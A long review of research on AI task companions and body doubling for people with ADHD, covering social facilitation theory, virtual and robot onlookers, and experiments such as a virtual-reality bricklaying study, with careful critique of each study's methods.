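# AI companions that watch or keep people company during tasks: effects on engagement and the risk of over-reliance for self-regulation

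## What are AI companions for work and study, and what is social presence?

A task companion is an AI system that accompanies or watches a person during a task without doing it for them. It can be on a screen, in a headset or in a robot. People use task companions while they study, work at a computer or do chores, usually because they find it hard to start alone or to keep going. Some only keep the person company, while others monitor the screen or webcam and step in when the person's attention wanders.

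A session can be simple. In *Design and Evaluation of a Socially Assistive Robot Schoolwork Companion*, O'Connell, Banga and colleagues (2024) set up small desk robots in the dorm rooms of college students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The student sits down with an assignment and presses start on a touch screen to begin a 25-minute countdown. The robot, Blossom, has a grey crocheted cover and stands beside the laptop. Once a minute it slowly raises and lowers its head, which the designers call a sigh, and it tilts or turns at irregular intervals. These movements don't depend on what the student does, and the researchers told the students this.

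ADHD is a neurodevelopmental condition marked by persistent inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity. It often impairs executive function, the mental processes people use to plan, start and stick with a task.

### What the companions perceive and what they do

Blossom runs on pre-programmed movements and involves almost no AI. It offers silent presence and perceives nothing. The students did have a camera pointed at them, because the researchers recorded the sessions for later analysis, so the robot was not the only possible source of a feeling of company. (The comparison week without the robot used the same camera.)

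Other companions work, or appear to work, alongside the person. The best-known model for these, Lofi Girl, is also not AI. It is an animated loop of a girl writing at a desk to calm music, which people leave running while they study. Researchers have begun to build three-dimensional artificial partners. In *You Are Not Alone*, Ara and colleagues (2025) tested one beside adults with ADHD who were laying bricks in virtual reality.

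A companion must observe what the user is doing before it can interrupt. Fomi, a program described in Supercar Blondie's *Stop slacking off because Fomi AI knows exactly when you stop working*, asks what the user is working on and then analyses the screen. It shows a green dot and a timer in the corner while the user works. The dot turns yellow when the user opens a potentially distracting site and red once the user engages with it, at which point an animated tomato splatters across the screen. The Intent Assistant, a research system by Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), likewise compares the screen with the user's stated intention.

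Webcam-based companions monitor the user's body instead. 长江云新闻's *13岁女孩造了个AI虚拟家长陪写作业* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes a homework website whose name means roughly "present". It detects when a child picks up a phone, falls asleep or leaves the seat, and gives a gentle reminder. It keeps no video and produces a report when the session ends. Zhu Shuhan, a 13-year-old from Shanghai, drew on her own experience of studying to build it in three or four days, and she toned down the lecturing to give children some room. In August 2026 the site was still in closed testing.

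Overlord goes much further. Its founders say that it uses the user's location, computer activity and health data, and that it can block devices, call the user, text the user's friends or take the user's money. They describe their aim as "an AI agent to replace self-control".

Check-in companions don't need to watch people as much, because people report to them. Focus Buddy, a product from two former members of Google's Pixel phone team, holds voice and text conversations and starts check-ins on its own. Theo's *ADHD-friendly workflow*, a page for a Stanford student prototype from fall 2025, describes a study companion that splits a goal into short timed tasks, checks in between them and celebrates each one the user finishes.

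One system can combine several of these functions. *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity* (Deshmukh, 2025) proposes a voice assistant that runs entirely on the user's device. It would infer attention from tab switching and idle time, then offer a nudge, a reflective question or plain company. Deshmukh drew on a survey of about 25 professionals with ADHD, several of whom wanted quiet support that adapts to their rhythm instead of following a fixed timer. The paper does not test whether the design works.

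### General assistants in the same role

General-purpose chatbots can also watch people during tasks. ChatGPT has video calls and screen sharing, which OpenAI's *Video Guidance with ChatGPT* (2025) presents as help with things like editing software and lighting. Tech Edition's *ByteDance adds real-time video chat to Doubao AI* reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has given its chatbot Doubao a similar function. Users start a voice call and turn on the phone's camera.

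Some parents use a chatbot's camera to help supervise homework. The Star's *China's parents are outsourcing the homework grind to AI* (2026), a New York Times report from March, describes Li Linyun, a mother in Hunan province who used to fight with her 10-year-old daughter over schoolwork and now has the chatbot Doubao supervise it. Doubao mostly tutors the girl, explaining grammar and marking photographed assignments. It can also monitor her posture, but Li seldom uses that function because her daughter dislikes feeling watched.

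Organisations that advise people with ADHD suggest gentler arrangements. Understood's *6 ways AI can help you manage ADHD symptoms* recommends setting a timer, opening a chatbot with voice input and narrating the work aloud. CHADD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD* suggests that ChatGPT can simulate accountability by checking in on progress. Advice and a newspaper profile show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. The product pages are advertisements, so their claims about focus need independent support.

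### Body doubling

Most of these systems are based on body doubling, an older practice in which a person does a task in the presence of someone else, who need not help, in order to start it or stay on it. The coach Linda Anderson describes the origin of the name in *The ADHD Body Double* (1996), an article for the Attention Deficit Disorder Association (ADDA). Anderson's client David, a retired vice president, ran three businesses from a home office. His papers were in order, and he had the time and the will to do routine tasks, but he could not stay on track. He admitted that he sometimes got more done if his wife sat in a chair nearby. Anderson had noticed the same thing with other clients and called it the body double.

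She advises finding someone quiet who can read, knit or work without engaging with the client. She is less sure why this helps. The client may feel responsible towards the body double and not want to waste their time, or may pick up their calm. She also suggests mirror neurons, though she concedes that their existence in humans is disputed, and the balancing of chi, which is untestable. The version that ADDA republished in February 2025 still states that no research proves the method's effectiveness.

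Body doubling is popular anyway. Michigan Public's *Come study with me*, an NPR report, found at least hundreds of body-doubling videos on YouTube, with tens of millions of views in total. Edward Hallowell, a psychiatrist who has ADHD, told NPR that people with the condition "respond magically to the presence of another person". The potential audience is large. The report cites about 7 million children diagnosed with ADHD in the United States as of 2022, and an estimate that 3% of adults worldwide have it. The report also distinguishes passive doubling, in which the other person just sits there, from active doubling, in which they take part, for instance by holding up objects and asking where each should go. Cleveland Clinic's *What Is ‘Body Doubling’ and Can It Help With ADHD?* recommends sessions of 20 to 90 minutes and counts video calls, libraries and cafés as suitable settings. View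 counts and clinicians' impressions are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much more work people get done.

Research on body doubling is thin, and much of it goes back to one online survey. Eagle and Ringland (2024), in *It Was Something I Naturally Found Worked and Heard About Later*, analysed answers from 220 people. Of these, 193 identified as neurodivergent, a term that covers ADHD, autism and other conditions, and 139 had ADHD. The researchers built a definition of body doubling from the responses, which O'Connell and colleagues reproduce with the counts. Having someone in the room came up 127 times, and having someone on a call or chat 27 times. The other person might be doing a different task (65) or a similar one (13). Only 23 described body doubling as a form of accountability, and 21 as something that helps a person stay on task. Respondents mentioned company far more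 often than accountability, though leaving accountability out of a definition doesn't mean they rejected it.

Three-quarters of the respondents used body doubling themselves, for household chores (86 people), studying (64), work (52) and self-care (35). Friends (132) and family (87) were the most common doubles, but 45 people used strangers online and 41 used videos or other media. The use of videos is the most relevant to AI, because a recorded video cannot detect whether the viewer is working. People who already body double had more reason to answer the survey, so the 75% is not an estimate for the general population. The survey also did not measure whether anyone worked better.

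Eagle and her co-authors derived two scales from the answers. The space/time scale runs from a body double who is in the same place at the same time as the person to one who shares neither, such as a recording. The mutuality scale runs from ambient companionship, with little awareness of each other, to an explicit partnership in which each expects the other to perform. Services such as Focusmate, which pairs strangers on video calls, involve high mutuality in real time. Many respondents preferred a setting with less pressure, such as a café.

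*A Roadmap of Mixed Reality Body Doubling for Adults with ADHD* (Tan, Hegemann and Gerken, 2026) splits the space/time scale into separate scales for space and time, so that it can include artificial doubles. A pre-programmed robot shares the person's space but not their time, because someone set its behaviour beforehand. The paper also treats an avatar much like a stranger in a café, because in both cases only the person who wants help is knowingly taking part. On the mutuality scale, Blossom belongs at the ambient end and Overlord at the other, with Fomi and the check-in products somewhere between.

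### Social presence and copresence

Social presence and copresence are two terms for what an AI companion might provide. Social presence is a person's sense that another social being is there, whether or not one is. Copresence is being together with another in a physical or virtual place, with both being somewhat aware of each other.

*Two's a Crowd* (Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) uses an account of copresence from the sociologists Campos-Castillo and Hitlin, who divide it into three components. Mutual attention means that two people focus on each other. Mutual emotion means that they consciously share each other's feelings. Mutual behaviour is a joint pattern in which one person mimics the other's movements.

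By that standard, today's task companions only partly achieve copresence. A student can glance at Blossom, but the robot does not sense the student. Fomi continuously processes the user's screen, while the user sees little more than a coloured dot. A voice assistant that answers what it hears comes closer to mutual attention. Mutual emotion is harder to attribute to any of them, because a program can produce encouraging words without any evidence that it shares the feeling. Influence on behaviour can also be one-way, since a viewer may start writing because Lofi Girl is writing, but she never copies the viewer.

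Social presence is easier to create. Jessica McCabe, who runs a YouTube channel on ADHD, points out in the NPR report that the maker of a cleaning video will never know whether the viewer is cleaning, but says viewers still feel a gentle social pressure. For *Side-by-side success*, Ainge (2025) interviewed Eagle and a fellow researcher, Bre Baltaxe-Admony, about why body doubling works. Baltaxe-Admony thought that being perceived mattered as well as accountability. One participant had described having to "cosplay" as a productive person. Experiments can test whether an AI produces the feeling of being perceived as reliably as a human does.

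Pimenova and colleagues use the term "human-AI copresence" to include tools that fall outside the definition of a task companion. They interviewed 14 software engineers with ADHD who worked with coding assistants that write part of the program. When such a developer reports better focus, it is hard to tell how much comes from the assistant's company and how much from its practical help.

### Self-regulation and engagement

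Self-regulation means directing one's own attention, effort and behaviour towards a goal. Michael Manos, a behavioural health specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, calls body doubling "external executive functioning" and compares it to having an administrative assistant follow you around all day. David had had such an assistant, and his trouble with routine tasks became obvious after he retired. One reader with ADHD, commenting under Anderson's article, wondered whether people who believe they need a double will feel like failures when they have to work alone. This worry is greater with an AI because it is available at any hour.

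It also matters whether a companion engages people in the task or in the product. Task engagement is the attention and effort a person gives to the task. Product engagement is the time and attention they give to the AI product, which may or may not serve the task. O'Connell and colleagues measured product engagement when they found that 10 of 11 students kept using the robot after they were no longer required to. The students evidently liked having it there, but they could have liked it without learning any more.

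Chatbots for friendship or romance, such as Replika, are built around the relationship, so talking is a good use of their users' time. A task companion is there to help someone get something done, such as an essay or the laundry, and a long conversation takes time away from it. Tan and colleagues partly capture this difference with three levels of awareness. The body double can be a background presence, something to glance at now and then, or a partner who demands continuous attention, as in a conversation held while working.

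In practice the two uses overlap. Theo's makers promise a companion "who keeps you company", and Eagle and Ringland's respondents wanted to feel less isolated as well as to finish things. A woman in her sixties with ADHD, living alone in Australia, commented on Anderson's article that she benefits from having someone there while she does chores she dreads. She added that she would probably prefer some talking too, because it fills the house with company, which she misses.

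## Does the mere presence of an artificial companion change performance?

Body doubling depends on the idea that another person's presence changes how someone works. Psychologists have studied this effect, called social facilitation, for more than a century. People typically do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones when others are present. The effect is real but small when the onlooker is human. Experiments with artificial onlookers have found improvement, impairment and no change, so it is hard to predict how a given companion will affect performance.

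### From Triplett to Zajonc

In 1898 Norman Triplett reported that children wound reels faster in pairs than alone. The children had been competing, which might have explained the result. But Floyd Allport later barred competition and still found that people wrote down chains of associated words faster in company, as Miller, Jun and colleagues recount in *Social interaction in augmented reality* (2019). Other researchers, though, found that people who learned nonsense syllables in front of others needed more attempts and made more errors than people who learned them alone.

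In 1965, Robert Zajonc reconciled the two sets of results by proposing that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens the dominant response, meaning whatever a person is most likely to do in that situation. Company therefore improves performance on simple or well-practised tasks, where the dominant response is usually right, and worsens it on difficult or unfamiliar ones, where that response is usually wrong. The paper revived the field. According to Seitchik (2016), only a few studies had appeared each year since 1920, but the number rose sharply after 1965.

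Zajonc also tested the idea on cockroaches. FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, an entry in an open-science collection, describes a 2020 replication attempt in which they were slower on both simple and complex tasks when other cockroaches were present. It thus reproduced the impairment on complex tasks but not the improvement on simple ones, a pattern that recurs with virtual onlookers.

### Three explanations

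Suppose a freelancer has to file a year's receipts and find a bug in a program this afternoon, with a companion in the room.

On Zajonc's account, the companion makes the freelancer more alert, which strengthens habits. Putting each receipt in the folder for its month is the right habit, so the filing speeds up. When fixing the bug, the freelancer's habit is to look where the last bug was, or to change a line and run the program again. If the fault is somewhere else, the freelancer repeats the wrong move with more energy. The companion doesn't have to watch or care for this to happen. Sutskova and Ford (2026), in *Social Facilitation of Creative Reflection*, call this the mere presence effect and link it to vigilance, a state of readiness for what others nearby might do. An AI should therefore affect performance to the extent that people react to it as something live and a little unpredictable.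 A robot that tilts its head at irregular intervals, as Blossom does, is more likely to have this effect than a dot in the corner of a screen, and the effect should fade as people get used to it.

Cottrell and colleagues argued in 1968 that people change how they work because they expect an onlooker to judge them, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension, and that presence alone is not enough. On this account, the freelancer files faster to look competent, and does worse on the bug because each failed attempt is embarrassing. A companion absorbed in a novel should change neither job. With an AI, the effect depends on whether the user thinks it can form an opinion, or that its records will reach a person who can. Blossom should therefore have no effect. The homework website that writes a report after each session might have a large one, although the apprehension may itself be a drawback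 for anxious people.

Researchers still disagree about this objection. *The combination of perception of other individuals and exogenous manipulation of arousal* (Ukezono, Nakashima and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments on both sides, and its own results fit poorly with Zajonc's theory. In the study, 110 people did simple sums, and in one condition a stranger first came in and sat across the room for three minutes. The stranger did not raise participants' blood pressure or heart rate compared with waiting alone. In a supplementary experiment, another person's presence during the sums was enough to improve performance, whether or not participants had exercised beforehand to raise their arousal.

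In Robert Baron's explanation, a companion draws some of the freelancer's attention, and the freelancer narrows the rest to the most important parts of the task. Darfler, Cruz-Garza and Kalantari (2022), in *An EEG-Based Investigation of the Effect of Perceived Observation on Visual Memory*, explain that this helps with a simple task by shutting out irrelevant information, but can hurt on a complex task that needs information from many places. Filing takes only a date and a folder, but debugging may take an error message, a function in another file and a memory of what changed yesterday, and the freelancer is more likely to miss one of them. A machine can distract people without having a mind, so Fomi's splattering tomato should have this effect, while a silent program out of sight should not.

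The Stroop test can help separate Baron's account from Zajonc's. People see colour words in mismatched ink, such as "green" in blue, and have to name the ink. The dominant response is to read the word, which is wrong, so on Zajonc's account arousal should make people worse. Darfler and colleagues describe experiments by Huguet's group in which people did better in company, which fits Baron's idea that company narrows attention. But a critical observer helped more than an inattentive one, which suggests that being judged also matters.

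### How large is the effect?

*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variance in the typical experiment. Company made people faster on simple tasks, and slower and less accurate on complex ones. It also made them slightly more accurate on simple tasks, but unpublished null results could eliminate that effect. Physiological arousal rose only when the task was complex, which is a problem for Zajonc's arousal explanation because something else must have sped up the simple tasks.

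Effects of this size are hard to detect. By a standard calculation, an experiment comparing people in company with people working alone needs about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the top of that range. For an effect at the bottom, it needs about 1,300 in each group. None of the experiments below had groups that large. Testing the same people in both conditions reduces the number needed, but small experiments still miss many real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

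A later meta-analysis by van Meurs, Greve and Strauss covers only movement, with 82 studies and 7,008 people. Company generally helped on tasks that depend on physical condition, but results differed for tasks that need coordination under time and precision pressure. Company is therefore probably better suited to chores like scrubbing the floor than to ones like threading a needle.

A quiet human companion does not reliably improve concentration either. *Peer Presence Effects on Eye Movements and Attentional Performance* (Tricoche, Ferrand-Verdejo and colleagues, 2020) came close to testing body doubling. It gave attention tests to 43 students, about half of whom sat beside a friend, colleague, sibling or partner who was filling in questionnaires and could not see how the student was doing. Company had no significant effect on a search for shapes on a screen or on a 13-minute test of sustained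 attention. Students in company were slower to look towards or away from a target when the two instructions were mixed, but a second group was faster in company when the instructions came in separate blocks.

### Early experiments with virtual onlookers

Researchers have put computer-generated onlookers into virtual environments since the early 2000s. They distinguish an agent, which software controls, from an avatar, which a person controls. In the early experiments, virtual onlookers made people worse at hard tasks but not better at easy ones. Park and Catrambone found the full classic pattern in 2007, with people doing worse at hard tasks and better at easy ones. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in augmented reality, where a headset adds virtual figures to the real room.

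In one study, participants solved anagrams for three minutes at a time, with or without a virtual person called Chris sitting across the room. Chris had a large effect in the first round. On average, people did better on easy anagrams with Chris there (8.8 out of ten, compared with 6.8 alone) and worse on hard ones (2.5, compared with 4.2 alone). Each average comes from 13 or 14 people. Every participant then did the other three combinations of difficulty and company, and across all four rounds Chris had no significant effect. In the second round, scores with and without Chris were almost identical. Practice may have hidden the effect, or people may have got used to a figure that just sat there. If they got used to it within 12 minutes of work, a similar companion would not be much use for a whole afternoon.

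Strojny, Dużmańska-Misiarczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Moderators of Social Facilitation Effect in Virtual Reality*, tested 48 firefighters on a task they already knew well. They randomly assigned each firefighter to a virtual road accident with or without bystanders and allowed five minutes to carry out the standard rescue sequence on six injured pedestrians. The 18 bystanders followed the firefighter with their eyes, and some filmed on their phones. Among the 44 firefighters with usable data, those with bystanders made 8.3 errors on average and those without made 9.7, which is not a significant difference. The bystanders seemed to help only the firefighters who later gave high ratings for copresence or the realism of the simulation.

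Strojny and colleagues argue that this counts against Baron's distraction theory, because the bystanders could have distracted every participant, yet only those who found them convincing improved. A distraction theorist could reply that unconvincing bystanders attract less attention.

The firefighters also gave their ratings after the task, so it is unclear whether feeling accompanied improved their work. The group with bystanders may have made fewer mistakes because they did less. They took 21 actions on average, compared with 25 in the other group, and just under 40% of actions were errors in both groups.

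Darfler and colleagues recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) while 21 people did two visual memory tasks in a virtual classroom. In half of the trials, a motionless figure stood beside the screen without explanation. With the figure present, people took 28% longer to pick out a complex shape from a set of altered copies (32 seconds for four trials instead of 25), but were equally accurate. The figure made no difference in the other task, which was to reproduce a pattern of coloured squares. The researchers also altered the furniture slightly when they added the figure, so the figure may not have caused all of the delay.

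The EEG recordings were supposed to help explain such effects, but the paper reports them inconsistently. According to its conclusion, theta waves, a slow rhythm associated with working memory, were stronger when the figure was present, but the results section describes them as weaker in the same brain regions at the same moments. The slower responses are compatible with distraction, but the brain data add little support for that explanation.

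### The same puzzles at home and in virtual reality

The closest tests of an AI companion come from a research group that varied what people believed about the companion. In *Impact of Video-Mediated Online Social Presence and Observance on Cognitive Performance* (Sutskova, Senju and Smith, 2022), people solved quick visual puzzles at home during a video call. Their companion was the researcher on live video, a cartoon character they knew the researcher controlled, or the same character when they were told an AI controlled it. The researcher secretly controlled the supposed AI too, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study. The analysis covers the 54 of 90 participants whose sessions ran properly and who believed what they had been told.

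Participants did better on the hard puzzles with a companion than alone, getting 82% right instead of 78% and answering about 95 milliseconds faster. The researchers had expected the reverse, as Zajonc's theory predicts. The benefit did not differ significantly between types of companion. The group with the supposed AI scored best overall, but that average includes the puzzles they did alone, so they may just have been better at puzzles.

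The team then moved the puzzles into virtual reality and got the opposite result. Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023), in *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*, analysed data from 103 people who sat in a virtual room with a humanoid figure, a camera on a tripod or an office fan. About half believed an AI would monitor them, and the rest expected a person. On the hard puzzles, people got 81% right with the humanoid, 91% with the camera and 88% with the fan. The humanoid lowered accuracy whether people thought a human or an AI was behind it. Because all three objects turned in the same way at the same times, movement alone cannot explain the difference.

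Sutskova and colleagues suggest that company may help in one setting and hurt in the other because virtual reality is more mentally taxing, though they note that people found the easy puzzles very easy even there. They also point out that participants had no visible body in the headset but appeared on camera at home.

A later experiment suggests that being on camera affects performance. In *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing* (Sutskova, Senju and Smith, 2025), 27 people switched their own camera, the companion's picture and screen sharing on and off. Accuracy rose from 83% to 85% when the participant's camera was on. Seeing the companion made no significant difference. Sharing the screen made people slightly faster on easy puzzles but no more accurate. The camera effect may also explain the 2022 result, because participants in that experiment had turned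 their cameras off when they worked alone.

In the 2025 paper, the companion was always an avatar controlled by a human, and participants with the camera on could see themselves as well as be seen. If the finding carries over to AI, a webcam companion may affect people more by filming them than by showing them a face. However, the finding may not apply to everyone who uses body doubling. The participants had no ADHD diagnosis and were told when to begin, so the experiment could not show whether company helps someone get started. The virtual bricklaying experiment with adults who have ADHD comes closer to that situation.

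### Does it matter whether a mind is watching?

If Cottrell was right, people should respond more to a human watching them than to an AI watching them. The 2022 and 2023 experiments both tested this. On the video call, the companion sometimes marked the participant's answers and sometimes turned away. Being watched had no consistent effect. Accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 73% to 79% when the live human watched, which just missed statistical significance. It did not change significantly when the supposed AI watched.

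In virtual reality, a message on the wall told participants when monitoring started and stopped. People who believed a human was watching slowed down by 54 milliseconds and lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Those who believed an AI was watching slowed down by 32 milliseconds and lost 0.3 points, and only the slowing was significant. Sutskova and colleagues conclude that monitoring by a person affects performance and monitoring by an AI does not. That conclusion is too strong, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing, and the interaction the researchers had planned as their test was not significant. They also excluded 19 people who didn't believe what they had been told about the monitoring or who was behind it.

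Sutskova and Ford repeat the strong version in their August 2026 paper, writing that only observation by a real human changed performance in the 2022 experiment. The 2022 paper describes that change as marginal. The 2026 paper proposes research and reports no new experiment. Sutskova and Ford want to know whether the presence of a human or an AI could deepen creative reflection, in which people step back and reconsider what they are making.

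Sutskova and Ford reason that reflection often begins when something interrupts the work, and that an onlooker is an interruption. A writer who wonders what the person across the table would think of a paragraph may notice what is wrong with it, but the same thought could stop the writer from finishing it. They therefore suggest that observation might help only when the work is less mentally demanding, and that people may be better off alone at some stages. They propose testing the effects of presence and evaluation separately, at different stages of the work, with both human and AI companions.

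Sutskova and Ford also question whether older findings about AI observers still apply. Participants in the earlier experiments imagined a program that tracked their answers. People now ask chatbots for relationship advice, and may care more about what a chatbot seems to think of them. Sutskova and Ford suggest testing whether more intelligent or more embodied systems create a stronger sense of company and of being evaluated.

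The mere presence of a companion seems able to affect people even if they don't believe it has a mind. A supposed AI on the video call helped about as much as a person, and a humanoid figure in virtual reality hurt performance regardless of who people thought was controlling it. An artificial companion seems most likely to affect people as a human would when it looks human, is still new to them and seems real. The evidence leans towards being watched by a human having more effect than being watched by an AI, but it is too weak to rule out an equal effect.

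An older argument for expecting a difference is that a computer-controlled character has no influence over a person's life outside the experiment. That was true of the characters in these studies, but not of a companion that reports to a parent or, like Overlord, can take the user's money. People may care about those consequences whether or not they think the AI has a mind.

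## Does working beside an AI body double help people stay on task?

In a virtual bricklaying experiment, adults with ADHD worked about 30% faster beside a supposed AI than alone, and about as fast as beside a person. Only 12 people took part, and a researcher was secretly controlling the AI. Other body-doubling experiments, which used people or animated figures as the doubles, found no significant effect on performance. None of the studies that measured performance used an AI that ran on its own.

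### The bricklaying experiment

Ara and colleagues began the work in *You Are Not Alone* by interviewing two construction safety managers, two construction workers with ADHD and a psychologist who specialises in the condition. One of the workers, a plumber's helper, said that watching the mechanic do the job kept them going, and that a bit of competition was healthy. The researchers therefore gave their body doubles the same task as the participant and displayed both workers' progress.

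They then recruited 12 adults with ADHD, aged 18 to 31, most of them university students. Each participant put on a headset, entered a virtual building site and copied a random three-colour pattern onto a wall of 50 bricks, then moved on to the next wall. Participants couldn't remove a brick once they had placed it. Every minute or so, a truck, cherry picker or crane started to move, and participants had to press a button when they noticed it.

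Everyone did this for 20 minutes in each of three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they met a student volunteer in person, waved to the volunteer's avatar in the headset and worked beside it on separate walls. In the third, the researchers told them that their neighbour, Remy, was an AI, although one of the researchers was moving it. Both doubles counted to eight before each brick to keep a steady pace. Remy also paused for ten seconds, made a deliberate mistake after five minutes and displayed captions as if talking to itself, such as "I gotta speed up...". The captions, which came from the language model GPT-5 and a set of rules, were the only part of Remy that involved AI.

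Participants laid 8.49 correct bricks per minute alone, 10.82 beside the person and 11.06 beside Remy. The conditions differed significantly overall (F(2,22) = 6.51, p = .006). Participants were significantly faster with either double than alone, but the two doubles did not differ significantly. Accuracy was 87% alone, 91% with the person and 89% with Remy, and these differences were not significant. Faster work without a significant gain in accuracy is roughly what one would expect from research on social facilitation in simple tasks.

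The doubles did not significantly affect how well people detected the moving machines. Most participants missed the crane, the only silent one. Some said in interviews that they noticed more of their surroundings when alone, because working with a double made them more absorbed in the bricklaying. Reduced awareness would be a serious drawback on a real site, and 12 people are too few to rule it out.

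After each session, participants rated how well they had stayed focused and how easily they had returned to the bricks after noticing a machine. Both ratings were significantly higher with either double than alone. But the paper reports the same test statistic (χ² = 18.82) for both questions, which may be a copying error.

Participants' ratings also matched the measurements poorly. They thought they had been more accurate with a double, but their measured accuracy had not significantly improved. They were clearly faster with a double, but their ratings of their speed did not differ significantly between conditions. If they misjudged their speed and accuracy, they may also have misjudged their focus, and the finding that doubles improved attention depends on their ratings of focus.

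The sample also leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. A calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that the true gain from Remy could plausibly be between 0.8 and 4.4 bricks per minute. For the difference between the two doubles, the same calculation gives a range from 1.5 bricks per minute in the person's favor to 1.9 in Remy's. A difference at either end of that range would be more than half of the average gain from having company, so it is too early to call an AI double as good as a human one.

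### What the participants said

Ten of the 12 participants said that working alone made them more distractible or slower. One felt more relaxed alone, but also less focused and more prone to mistakes. Another said the double reminded them that bricklaying was the only thing to do and that someone was observing. Of the two who disagreed, one felt more focused alone and found another person's presence distracting. The other noticed no change in productivity but enjoyed the task more in company.

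Participants disagreed about which double was better. Some preferred the person because the pressure felt real, and one of them found Remy boring to be around. Others found the person awkward and liked being free of judgement. One compared Remy to "having a stuffed animal to talk to". Ara and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between motivational pressure and psychological safety. That is a reasonable summary of the interviews, but the experiment did not measure pressure or anxiety.

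Several people said their choice would depend on the task. One thought an AI would be enough for mindless, repetitive work. Another would want a person for studying, because "AI doesn't care". A third said Remy was easy to ignore because it was just a computer. They had all spent only 20 minutes with Remy, doing the kind of repetitive work an AI seemed good enough for, so their views on studying with an AI are guesses.

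Participants had mixed reactions to Remy's captions. One said the captions gave a small feeling of companionship and made the task less boring. Another liked the encouraging captions, but wondered "am I doing a mistake too?" when reading about Remy's mistakes.

### Presence, pace and the AI label

A person controlled both doubles, so even the participants who felt free of judgement beside Remy were working beside a researcher. The experiment therefore mostly tested what happens when people believe their companion is an AI, and it suggests that this belief doesn't remove the benefit.

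The comparison does not cleanly test even the effect of the label, because participants had met the human double face to face and exchanged a wave, while Remy had captions, a scripted pause and a scripted mistake. These differences could have offset each other. The five survey questions did not cover whether participants believed that Remy was an AI, although the remark about it being just a computer suggests that at least one did.

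How much the hidden operator matters depends on the task. A program could easily count to eight and place a brick, so an automated Remy might do just as well on the virtual building site. A companion that had to respond to someone's essay as they wrote it would be much harder to automate, and the result provides little evidence about whether it would help.

A bigger problem is that the doubles came with extra information. Participants working alone saw only their own progress bar. With a double, they also saw a second bar and a small camera feed of the other worker. The feed probably mattered little, since eight of the 12 said they hardly looked at it. But the second bar may have had a large effect, because participants said they adjusted their pace to it, and one said the competitiveness and pressure "definitely makes you go faster".

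The doubles' pace makes competition a plausible explanation. If they counted at about one number per second, they laid at most 7.5 bricks per minute, slower than the participants' average when working alone. Many participants would then have seen themselves ahead. One said that the bar helped because it showed "I'm doing better compared to the others". A faster double might have motivated people more or discouraged them, and some participants worried that falling behind would be discouraging.

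One participant also copied the double's method of laying bricks in columns, which is practical help rather than company. To separate these influences, an experiment could show some participants a rival's progress bar without a visible double, and others a double without a progress bar. It could also include a double who is busy with something else, as a companion in a café would be.

The setting also limits the result. Like the video-call experiments, the study could not show whether company helps people get started. A headset also blocks out the phone and the open browser tab, which are more common distractions than a passing cherry picker. Novelty could account for some of the gain over just 20 minutes. Ara and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only short-term effects and one version of each double.

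### Robots as study companions

Researchers have done less to test whether robots help people work faster, but students have used them while doing their own work. O'Connell and colleagues cite a 2012 laboratory experiment by Riether's group in which people did better beside a robot than alone, and about as well as beside a human. In another, by Wechsung's group in 2014, people did worse on a complex task beside a very human-like robot than beside one that looked less human. A small crocheted robot like Blossom may therefore be a better choice than a lifelike one.

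The Blossom study ran for three weeks. Students had to do at least 250 minutes of schoolwork with the robot in one week, and the same amount without it in another. In the week after the compulsory robot week, using it was optional. Students averaged 93 minutes with it that week, and two to four of the 11 started a session each day. There was no optional week without the robot, so it is unclear whether Blossom led anyone to study more than they would have anyway. The researchers add that some students may have kept using it because they missed the email saying that sessions were now optional, or because they wanted to please the research team.

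In questionnaires, students' scores for executive skills did not change significantly between the start and end of the study, and students rated their work as equally demanding with and without the robot. The study did not measure how much work they completed or how well they did it.

The interviews were more favourable, but mixed. Five students said they were less distracted with Blossom, and four said they got more done. But six found the robot's jerky movements distracting, and eight disliked the noise of its motors. Two said the effort of ignoring it made them concentrate harder, and two imagined it was disappointed when they lost focus.

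Three students found it easier to begin studying because the robot was new and fun. There is little other evidence on getting started, and the novelty may wear off. O'Connell and colleagues mention an earlier study in which nine students used robotic cats less and less over six weeks. The students who studied with the robot, though, often started sessions late in the evening, sometimes between 1 and 3 a.m., when a robot may be the only company available.

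Eight of the 11 students said that being on webcam changed how they behaved, and some left their phones alone, for example. The webcam ran in every compulsory session, with or without the Blossom robot, so it could have hidden a benefit of the robot by making students so attentive that Blossom could add little.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Motivating Students' Self-study with Goal Reminder and Emotional Support*, tested whether a robot should do more than sit with students. Students brought their own work to a quiet office and spent two hours with NAO, a small humanoid robot that a researcher controlled remotely. NAO first helped them set a specific goal, such as solving three programming problems. It then pretended to read a digital book, occasionally turning a page with a gesture.

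For 21 of the 74 students in the analysis, that was all NAO did unless they asked it something. In the other two groups, it spoke when students seemed distracted, or after half an hour if they didn't. It reminded one group of their goal and encouraged the other.

The extra support did not significantly affect whether students met their goals. In the quiet-robot group, 76% said they met or exceeded their goals, compared with 69% of those who got reminders and 74% of those who got encouragement. Ratings of productivity and concentration did not differ significantly either. Even so, students who got reminders were more willing to rely on the robot in future than those with the quiet robot.

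Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both kinds of support helped students refocus. NAO spoke to a distracted student 77 times, and 61 times (79%) the student was working again 30 seconds later. But people often return to work without prompting, and the researchers did not check how often students with the quiet robot did so. The other 144 interventions reached students who were already working, and the paper does not report how many broke their concentration.

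The researchers recruited the group with the quiet robot in a separate phase and paid those students $20 instead of $40, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also had no group without a robot, so it can't show whether NAO's presence helped, although few students with the quiet robot mentioned being motivated by its presence.

Students who treated NAO as a social being, for instance by thanking it or asking about its book, were more likely to reach their goals. But the researchers looked for this behaviour partly at the end of the session, when students who had finished their work had more reason to be friendly, so the result does not show that a more sociable robot would raise achievement.

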